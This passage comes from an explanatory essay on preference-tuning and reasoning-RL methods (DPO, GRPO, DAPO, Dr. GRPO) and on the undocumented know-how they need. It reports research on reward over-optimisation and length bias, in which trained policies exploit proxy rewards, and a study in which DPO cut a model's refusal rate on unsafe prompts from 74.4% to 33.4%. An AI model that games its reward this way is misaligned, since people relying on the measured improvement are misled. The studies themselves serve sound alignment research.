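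If the rumour was accurate, insiders were gaining several times as much from PPO as a capable open team could. Better knowledge of how to run it may explain the gap, but so could larger reward models, better preference data or benchmarks that suited PPO. Meta preferred DPO even though it also had money, data and experience with PPO.

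## What know-how does DPO need in its turn?

DPO has few hyperparameters to set. The learning rate and $\beta$ have published defaults, leaving a team to choose how long to train. Research since 2024 has shown that results depend heavily on when training stops and how the preference pairs were made, and the loss function doesn't specify either.

### Choosing β and stopping in time

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO.

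They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to ordinary RLHF described the curve well:

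$$\text{quality} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, but $a$ and $b$ come from fitting finished runs, so the formula can't locate the peak for a new model and dataset.

With a small $\beta$, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the pairs and then got worse, so even a single pass through the data was too long. In the training logs, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size. A team therefore has to save checkpoints, generate answers from each and have someone compare them.

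In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned each method thoroughly, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, or at least 24 runs for each combination of model and dataset. The original DPO code needed roughly 11 GPU-hours for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so 24 runs would take about 264 GPU-hours. Many laboratories have that much compute, but this tuning takes far more work than running one command. They also warn that some codebases use the name "beta" for the weight of one part of the loss, so a value copied from another method may control something else.

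### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers' log-ratios. In the earlier example, the chosen summary of the student's post had a log-ratio of 3 and the rejected one −2, which gave a loss of 0.474 at $\beta = 0.1$. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, but the chosen summary is then only about a seventh as likely as it was under the reference model, and the probability lost by both summaries goes to other text.

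DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To keep the test simple, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt whose answers were one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

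In their explanation, the model's last layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's raw score measures how well its vector matches the model's internal vector for the text so far. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first of which stands for negation, "No" is (1, 0.5), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is (−1, 0.5), which points away from negation. Adding it to the internal vector changes the score of "No" by −0.75, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1.25. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

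The effect can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. The training was meant only to make the model refuse, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out prompts.

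Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which rewards the chosen answer directly, prevented the drop. Filtering the data worked better. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two answers, which takes one pass over the dataset. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate.

This complicates the advice, drawn from Tang and colleagues' experiments, to train on answers the policy might have written itself. Here the policy wrote both answers, and they were too alike.

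A falling probability for the chosen answers isn't always a fault. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on those same answers, so almost any movement away from that model makes the answers less likely. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first rose while the chosen answers became less probable, and dropped only later. An engineer who sees the probability falling in a log has to read samples to find out which outputs became more likely instead.

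### Three extra tokens, twice the length

The chosen summaries in OpenAI's Reddit data average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO turned these small differences into answers about twice as long on average, and longer still at smaller values of $\beta$.

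An experiment with bold headings helps to explain such a large jump. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer. After they trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three-heading answers lowered the number to 4.4. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward the number of headings in the examples, while DPO learns the direction of the difference between the two answers and can continue far past both.

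Park and colleagues corrected for length by adding a term to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. At the start of training, the push from a pair is proportional to 0.5. If the chosen summary has 30 tokens, the rejected one 16 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the extra term is 0.7 and the push falls to 0.33. If the shorter summary had won, the push would rise to 0.67. Pairs in which the longer answer won therefore count for less.

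The paper gives $\alpha$ for Reddit summaries as 0.05 in one place and lists 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, the push from the pair in the example would fall to 0.001, so a reader who wrongly used that value would train almost as if the pair were not in the dataset.

With Park's length correction, models trained at a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of uncorrected models at $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were 15 to 20 points higher. An uncorrected dialogue model reached its best win rate in the first tenth of an epoch, and further training only made its answers longer and moved it further from the reference model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a different correction and reports answers 10–40% shorter with better results. But Rafailov and colleagues tested Park's correction in 2024 and still found over-optimisation, so length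 is only one of the features that DPO can push too far.

Checking the training data doesn't reveal DPO's length bias. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variation on answers the trained policy wrote.

### Formatting mistakes that raise no error

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, and code called the chat template inserts special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the training program uses a different template from the software that later serves the model, the loss still starts at the expected 0.693 and falls normally, because the policy and the reference model read the same wrong text. The deployed model then answers slightly worse than it did in training, for no visible reason.

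Masking can fail in a similar way. A shared prompt cancels out of the DPO loss, but some datasets pair whole conversations that diverge after the first question. The user's later messages then differ between the two conversations and don't cancel, so an unmasked loss trains the policy to make the user's messages more likely in the preferred conversation and less likely in the rejected one.

A third mistake comes from combining chosen answers from one source with rejected answers from another. A stray leading space or a missing end marker on one side then separates the two sets perfectly, and DPO will learn that difference along with any difference in quality. The usual defence against all three mistakes is to print a few examples exactly as the model receives them, with the mask, and compare them with what the serving software sends. Papers seldom report such errors, probably because a team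 that finds one fixes it and starts again.

In *Research in the Wild*, slides about their work on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe similar trouble at a larger scale, where "every random problem that can hit will". Their fixes include changes to the settings for communication between GPUs, to how the software splits the model among them, and to details of the forward pass.

### Who writes the answers, and who judges them

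By early 2024, most popular open preference datasets were synthetic: a model such as GPT-4 judged answers from other models. As Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* explains, GPT-4 favours long answers and answers in its own style, so the chosen answers mostly came from OpenAI's models or resembled their output. DPO then made the policy chattier. The choice of judge therefore affects the finished model even though the judge is not part of the loss.

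For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of mostly strong models. GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. Geng and colleagues tested whether this was necessary. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. They counted the larger model's answer as better without scoring either.

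| Preference data for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The best low-compute dataset matched the high-compute one, although it took about 6% as much computation to generate and the model that wrote its chosen answers scored only 57.5. The rule for labeling these pairs was that the larger model's answer wins. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of them, and using its labels instead gave about the same result, 62.9.

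This is the delta learning that Olmo 3 later adopted. Geng and colleagues explain that the model can learn from the gap between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself. However, the recipe removes strong models only from the preference stage, since the SFT model had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers.

They then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, to find how far apart in quality the chosen and rejected answers should be. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The chosen answers also had to be roughly as good as the starting model's own, but making them better than that added little.

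Two datasets made the model worse. In both, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probability of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than anything the policy writes, DPO trains it to avoid good behaviour. This mismatch is easy to create by accident, since a newcomer would probably use the strongest models available. But answers from small Qwen models worked well for the Tülu policy, so training on a different model's answers is not enough to cause the failure.

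According to Geng and Lambert, the Olmo 3 team eventually added answers from weak models to the judge's pool, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and included pairs labeled by model size instead of by a judge. The developers of SmolLM3, another open model, settled on a similar setup.

The slides also list problems the team had not expected from the research paper. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Another version scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which the team traced to length bias. The slides comment only "wtf" on how to mix prompts from different sources, and give no method.

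### Eight losses under equal tuning

In mid-2024, Interconnects counted seven loss functions for the DPO trainer in TRL alone, with more on the way. A newcomer had to choose among losses whose inventors each reported an improvement.

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight of these methods the same SFT stage and the same tuning grid. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's output 35.6% of the time. Seven of the eight methods raised this to between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2%. ASFT originally lacked a $\beta$, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate by 43.4 points, far more than the differences among the tuned methods.

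On general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts. These four losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend on the difference between the two answers. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they push each answer up or down separately, and they won 13.5% to 17.3%. The pointwise losses did worse even though they directly push up the chosen answer's probability, which might seem a natural fix for likelihood displacement.

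According to the paper's introduction, all methods do "similarly or worse than DPO" after tuning, but SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher on this test. The margins of error overlap, so a team that already has DPO working probably has little reason to switch.

### What teams publish and what they keep

Researchers have documented DPO's main failures unusually well. Razin and colleagues released their code, Park and colleagues' correction adds only one term, and anyone with two small open models can use Geng and colleagues' method to make preference pairs. Most of this work appeared within about two years of the DPO paper, whereas PPO users waited longer for a comparable list.

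Much less is public about how to combine these findings in a real model. Lambert describes his RLHF Book as distilling research "often hidden within large technology companies", and even open teams publish only fragments. Geng and Lambert report that one SFT model scored lower than another but was much better after DPO, so a team that chose between them by score before DPO would have picked the wrong one. They don't explain in their slides what distinguished the two, so other teams can only run DPO on several SFT models and compare the results.

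## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning bring the know-how problem back?

From late 2024, laboratories trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. The best-known results were OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Checkable answers remove much of what made RLHF hard, because the reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Engineers have no reward model to train or normalise, and no risk of reading its score at the wrong token. But the policy has to write fresh answers throughout training, which DPO had made unnecessary, and the answers now run to thousands of tokens.

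### Four answers to one question

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping PPO's value head: it is usually a network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), long reasoning makes this training harder because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

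GRPO replaces the value head's predictions with a comparison. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie between 50 and 100, and the policy answers it four times, with 10, 9, 11 and 10. The right answer is 10, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. (PyTorch's default formula for the standard deviation would give ±0.87.) The mean replaces the value head as the estimate of how well the current policy does on this question. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which step of the reasoning went wrong. The advantages then go into PPO's clipped loss.

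REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which Ahmadian and colleagues recommended, would give ±0.67 here. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give ±0.5. These values differ only by a constant factor, 4/3 for groups of four, so the division is what distinguishes GRPO from REINFORCE Leave-One-Out.

DeepSeek adds the KL penalty directly to the loss. For each token, it calculates $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This is never negative. In the earlier example, "usually, he would", the comma had become less likely and received a small bonus under PPO. Here it receives a penalty of 0.06 before the program multiplies by $\beta$.

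GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so it needs a fairly large group of them. Lambert notes that it often uses far more than other methods do. DeepSeek used 64 answers per prompt for its 2024 maths model and 16 for R1.

### Thirty points against forty-seven

The GRPO formula was public, and outsiders tried it as soon as R1 appeared. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, opens by complaining that "key technical details of state-of-the-art reasoning LLMs are concealed", and names o1 and R1 as examples. The team had run GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model.

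They then changed one thing after another, keeping each change as they went.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper limit on the probability ratio | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + drop questions that were all right or all wrong | 50 |

Two of these changes deal with unfinished answers, which OpenAI had handled in 2019 with a fixed score of −1. An answer that reaches the length limit may contain sound reasoning, and a fixed penalty trains the policy against that reasoning. The team therefore left such answers out of the loss, and later added a penalty that grows with length, from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens thus earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

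The last change added the most. If all 16 answers to a question are right, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. As the policy improves, this happens to more questions, and the effective batch shrinks. To prevent this, the team kept sampling until the batch was full of questions with both right and wrong answers.

The table doesn't show how much each change contributes on its own, because every figure depends on the changes above it. The paper also doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the random variation in the model's answers but doesn't account for variation between training runs. The test has 30 problems, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem.

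The 17-point gap at the start can't all be due to missing know-how either. DeepSeek had its own training questions, and the *DAPO* team had to build a set of 17,000. They rewrote many of these so that a simple program could check the answer. For example, they changed a question with the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ to ask for the sum of the three integers in that expression, which is 19. *DAPO*'s introduction is more cautious than its abstract, and suggests only that critical details "may have been omitted" from DeepSeek's report.

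### A clip limit of 10

The original R1 report, from January 2025, left out the learning rate, the clip limit and the number of answers per question for the first stage of reinforcement learning. A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, gives all three. The clip limit $\varepsilon$ is 10, fifty times the usual 0.2, and DeepSeek writes that it "plays a crucial role in training". With a lower value, many tokens stop contributing to the update. The list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large limit. The supplement to the version in the journal Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also has sections on the training software and on how GRPO compares with PPO.

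*DAPO* had described how the same obstacle affects unlikely tokens. The usual limit doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but training stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. Promising but unlikely steps therefore become more likely only slowly, while the policy's existing habits can strengthen freely. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the answers to some questions became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 lets the unlikely token reach 0.0128, while DeepSeek's limit would let it reach 0.11.

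Both teams thought the standard limit was too tight, but their remedies differ so much that outsiders didn't really recover DeepSeek's recipe. They found another that worked, much as Collins's laboratories built lasers with banister rails for electrodes. Their work also qualifies the earlier finding that the clip hardly matters, because DeepSeek and the DAPO team both made 16 updates on each set of answers, which gives the ratios time to change.

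Even the 2026 version leaves unclear whether the ratio is computed for each token or for the whole answer. Its formula uses the probability of a whole answer, whereas the one in *DeepSeekMath* uses the probability of each token. These are very different quantities for an answer of several thousand tokens. DeepSeek's remark about tokens losing their gradient suggests that the program clips token by token.

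### Dividing by the length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), released four days after *DAPO*, reported two faults in GRPO's formula itself. The team came from Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore.

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers. Suppose the four answers about prime numbers had the lengths in the table. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes each token's probability up or down, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

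| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (right) | 1 | 200 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 9 (wrong) | −1 | 100 | −2.50 | −0.56 |
| 11 (wrong) | −1 | 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| 10 (right) | 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

GRPO penalizes each token in the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token in the short one, which favors longer wrong answers. DeepSeek and others had taken the growing length of their models' answers as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth comes from this bias. It is uncertain whether this applies to R1, because the formula in DeepSeek's report doesn't divide by length and DeepSeek hasn't published the code.

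The other fault is dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.24 when one answer in 16 is right and 0.5 when half are right, so very hard and very easy questions get about twice the weight of questions of medium difficulty.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy stayed about the same and wrong answers became much shorter. Because they removed both at once, the comparison doesn't show whether dividing by the standard deviation does any harm. The DAPO team kept that division. DAPO's equal weighting of tokens, shown in the last column of the table, deals only with length and added one point.

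The length bias was older than GRPO. The team checked five public programs for PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and all five divided each answer's loss by its length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* included the division in its statement of PPO's own objective. Libraries had spread the mistake along with useful implementation details, and people who published results on PPO for reasoning in early 2025 were using it without knowing.

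### A template that broke the model

R1 had supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning, but its forerunner, R1-Zero, started from the base model. DeepSeek put each question for R1-Zero in a short template with instructions to think first and then answer, and many outsiders copied it. Liu and colleagues tested the template on Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's.

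The 1.5-billion-parameter version's score fell from 33.1% to 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 40% whichever template it started with, provided the set of questions suited the template. A team that copied DeepSeek's template would have seen its model's score rise fivefold, but most of that gain would have been recovery of what the template had lost.

Liu and colleagues suspect the reason is that Alibaba's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the format the model handles best. This would also help explain why so many reproductions of R1-Zero used Qwen models. When the team tried a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning barely helped until they had given it further pretraining on mathematics. With the right base model, reinforcement learning took little compute. Their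 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight A100 processors, or 216 GPU-hours.

### Two months, and a year

Outsiders closed these gaps in months, whereas the gaps in PPO had taken them years. R1 appeared in January 2025, and by the end of March the DAPO team and Liu's team had each published a diagnosis and working code. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), also from that March, gives a version of GRPO that weights tokens equally, as DAPO does, so several groups were looking at the same problem at once.

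They also had better tools. The DAPO team built its program on verl and released it with the dataset, so verl users could run the changes instead of reimplementing them from a formula. Scoring was easier too, because a maths answer is either right or wrong, and a team can find out within hours that it has scored 30 rather than 47.

Diagnostic judgement has remained harder to pass on. According to *DAPO*, small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in results, and well-founded expectations about a change often prove wrong. Reward on the training questions was often a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. The team recommends watching answer length, reward and entropy (how uncertain the policy is about its next token). They found that a slow rise in entropy was a good sign, but the reader still has to decide what counts as slow. Zheng and colleagues gave similar advice for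 PPO in 2023.

PPO remained in use for reasoning. Two of the public reproductions whose code Liu's team checked, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used it with a value head. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a benchmark of competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse at a $\lambda$ of 0.95, the default in most public programs, but nearly matched GRPO at a $\lambda$ of 1. A default inherited from games and robotics had therefore made PPO look unsuited to reasoning. Ahmadian and colleagues had already found that 1 worked best for RLHF. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needs less tuning and no value network. Several of the DAPO contributors had traced PPO's collapse on long answers to how the value model is trained, which suggests that engineers could fix the problem.

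### Two programs, two probabilities

Long answers created a problem that OpenAI's 2019 code didn't have. To generate thousands of tokens at a reasonable speed, teams use model-serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, but they update the model in separate training software such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with the same weights, the two systems assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

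Computers round after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right, but 0.6 when the last two numbers are added first. A language model performs billions of operations, usually at much lower precision, and the two programs perform them in different orders. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where they even assign the highest probability to different tokens.

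The mismatch distorts the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO clip. Suppose the sampling software picked a token with a probability of 0.50, and the training software gives it 0.46 with the same weights. A program that uses the sampler's probability starts with a ratio of 0.92 before any update. A program that recalculates the old probability in the training software starts at exactly 1, so the logged ratio looks normal, but the tokens still came from a slightly different policy from the one the update assumes. If updates then raise the token's probability in the training software to 0.55, the ratio is 1.10 by the first method and 1.20 by the second, and the usual clip takes effect at 1.20.

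*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as two ratios,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})},$$

where $\rho_t$ measures the update and $k_t$ the mismatch. Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for those that wrote the answer. In the example $k_t$ is 0.92. Multiplying a token's contribution by $k_t$ corrects for the sampler having picked it too often, a technique that statisticians call importance sampling.

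The correction is incomplete because $k_t$ adjusts for the choice of one token but not for the text before it, which also came from the sampler. Correcting for the whole answer would mean multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which quickly becomes unstable. If the two programs differ by a random 1% or so per token, the product over 10,000 tokens will typically be off by a factor of nearly 3 in either direction, and a few answers would then dominate the update.

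In 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling as a compromise. It caps the ratio at a fixed value. Others dropped the extreme cases altogether. *Beyond Precision* (February 2026) found that such corrections sometimes only postpone a collapse. The paper's subtitle calls the mismatch "an optimization problem", and its proposed fix is a learning-rate schedule. That fix, if it holds up, resembles the advice in older PPO checklists, which recommend a lower learning rate for many problems.

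By October 2026, researchers had moved on to separating the causes of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes rounding, which stays roughly constant during a run, from lag, which occurs when the sampler uses older weights than the trainer and grows with update size. Truncated importance sampling and a newer method called score centring address rounding. Other remedies address lag, and one lowers the learning rate when too few samples are still informative.

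The paper also lists an older cause. A sampler that uses top-p filtering may report a token's probability from before the filter. If the filter keeps tokens worth 90% of the total probability, a token reported at 0.45 was actually sampled with probability 0.50. This mistake resembles leaving out the sampling temperature when rescoring, and the fix is for the sampler to report probabilities from the distribution it actually drew from. The other mismatches have no such simple fix. In experiments the paper describes, the outcome of each correction depended on where the mismatch came from, so a team has to find the source in its own system before choosing a correction.

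## Did simpler objectives make RLHF easier to copy?

The argument that DPO opened up RLHF assumes that PPO's unwritten details kept outsiders away and that DPO made those details unnecessary. If both are true, RLHF should have become easier to copy after DPO appeared in May 2023. Copying RLHF can mean running the procedure to train a model on preferences, or it can mean building a chatbot as good as the ones that leading companies sell. DPO helped much more with the first than with the second.

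### PPO outside the large laboratories

PPO's details probably delayed outsiders by about a year after ChatGPT, but they didn't keep everyone out. Xwin-LM, a family of chat models built on Llama 2 and released in autumn 2023, used PPO with preferences distilled from stronger models. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM at 95.8%, the highest score of any open model. That is above GPT-4's own 91.2%, so the test is a poor guide to overall quality, but the Xwin-LM team had clearly got PPO working.

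Few open models were trained successfully with PPO. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that his own team's PPO models were the first decent ones since StableVicuna, more than a year earlier, though he overlooked Xwin-LM or didn't count it.

DPO removed the value head, advantage estimation and sampling during training, but it turned out to need know-how of its own.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

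The best evidence that DPO made the procedure easier comes from two chat models released within six months of the DPO paper. Fourteen people, most of them at Hugging Face, released Zephyr in October 2023. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on answers to 64,000 prompts, with scores from GPT-4 rather than hired annotators. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

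On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. The team also tested versions of Zephyr with some of the training changed:

| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 |
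| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the best-scored answers | 6.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 |
| Final model, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 |

The model scored within 0.22 points of Llama 2 Chat before any preference training. DPO then added 0.70 points, a gain that further fine-tuning on the same data didn't produce. Most of the score therefore came from a good base model and from text written by OpenAI's models. The team also warned that GPT-4 as a judge favours models distilled from it.

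A month later, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used Zephyr's DPO settings to train Tülu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and were surprised that the settings worked at every size. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1%, just behind Xwin-LM. Ivison and colleagues needed only one line to explain that stable training required a learning rate of 5e-7, half the default in the original DPO paper.

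DPO at this scale still took a lot of compute. Training ran for about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 processors (256 chips), or some 43,000 chip-hours. The model also got worse on some benchmarks. Its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1.

Both teams included experienced researchers. Two of Zephyr's developers, Shengyi Huang and Leandro von Werra, were reconstructing OpenAI's 2019 PPO code at the time. They were among the few outsiders who could have used PPO, so their choice of DPO is good evidence that it was easier, but weaker evidence that a beginner could have done the same. The *Zephyr* team also thanked three of DPO's inventors for sharing their insights, and Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2. Know-how still spread through personal contact, as it had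 with Collins's lasers, although there was much less of it to pass on.

### Replacement, documentation and packaging

While DPO was replacing PPO, other people were writing down PPO's details and building them into libraries. These efforts overlapped:

| Date | Event | What lowered the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Checklist of 37 PPO details | Documentation |
| By late 2022 | trlX, a library for RLHF at larger scale | Packaging |
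| May 2023 | DPO | Replacement |
| July 2023 | Zheng and colleagues' report on PPO | Documentation |
| October 2023 | Hugging Face's account of OpenAI's 2019 code | Documentation |
| October 2023 | Zephyr, trained with DPO in the TRL library | Replacement and packaging |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 70B | Replacement |
| March 2024 | Reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation results | Documentation |

Most of the documentation of PPO for language models came out too late to explain Zephyr. It mainly helped people who still wanted PPO, since DPO users didn't need most of it. In the 2024 reproduction, Huang's team at Hugging Face described DPO as "a more accessible alignment technique" and noted that TRL and other popular libraries already included it.

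The effect of packaging is harder to separate from that of DPO. TRL had offered PPO for years and few strong chat models had come out of it, so a library alone was not enough. But the Zephyr team built on existing software, using TRL with a program for spreading a model over many processors. DPO also made packaging more effective, because its short loss is easy to add to a library and users can check that it was added correctly.

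Two other changes in 2023 were unrelated to the loss function. Open base models improved quickly, with Llama 2 in July and Mistral 7B in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and it could label preferences in place of human annotators. Lambert wrote in Interconnects at the start of 2025 that AI feedback for RLHF had only become possible with models of GPT-4's quality. He estimated that a human preference label cost $5 to $20 and an AI label less than a cent. At these prices, the 50,000 labels that Hugging Face had thought necessary in 2022 would cost $250,000 to $1 million from people and less than $500 from a model.

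PPO users also benefited from cheap labels and better base models, as Xwin-LM shows. Without DPO, small teams would probably still have produced good open chat models in 2023 and 2024, but fewer of them and with more failed runs. DPO let an experienced team do the preference stage in an afternoon of computing, but it contributed much less to making the resulting models competitive.

### What the formula left scarce

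Meta's post-training costs seem to have risen after it switched from PPO for Llama 2 to DPO for Llama 3, which suggests that PPO was not the main expense. Lambert's rough estimates are $10–20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, with a team of about 200 people. DPO may still have saved money, since the later models were larger and had to do more. Most of the money evidently went on staff and data. Lambert also estimated that Tülu 3, which used DPO and bought no human data, cost more than $1 million.

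Llama 3 also allows a fairly direct comparison of results, because Meta released the base model and outsiders could start from the same weights and use the same kind of loss. In mid-2024, Lambert wrote that his team's versions, some trained with DPO and some with PPO, still performed well below Meta's own, especially at 70 billion parameters. The difference must have come from something other than the loss function, such as data, tuning or distributed training software. Lambert suspected the software in particular, and described the open tools as "extremely fickle and out of touch with the techniques that industry is using".

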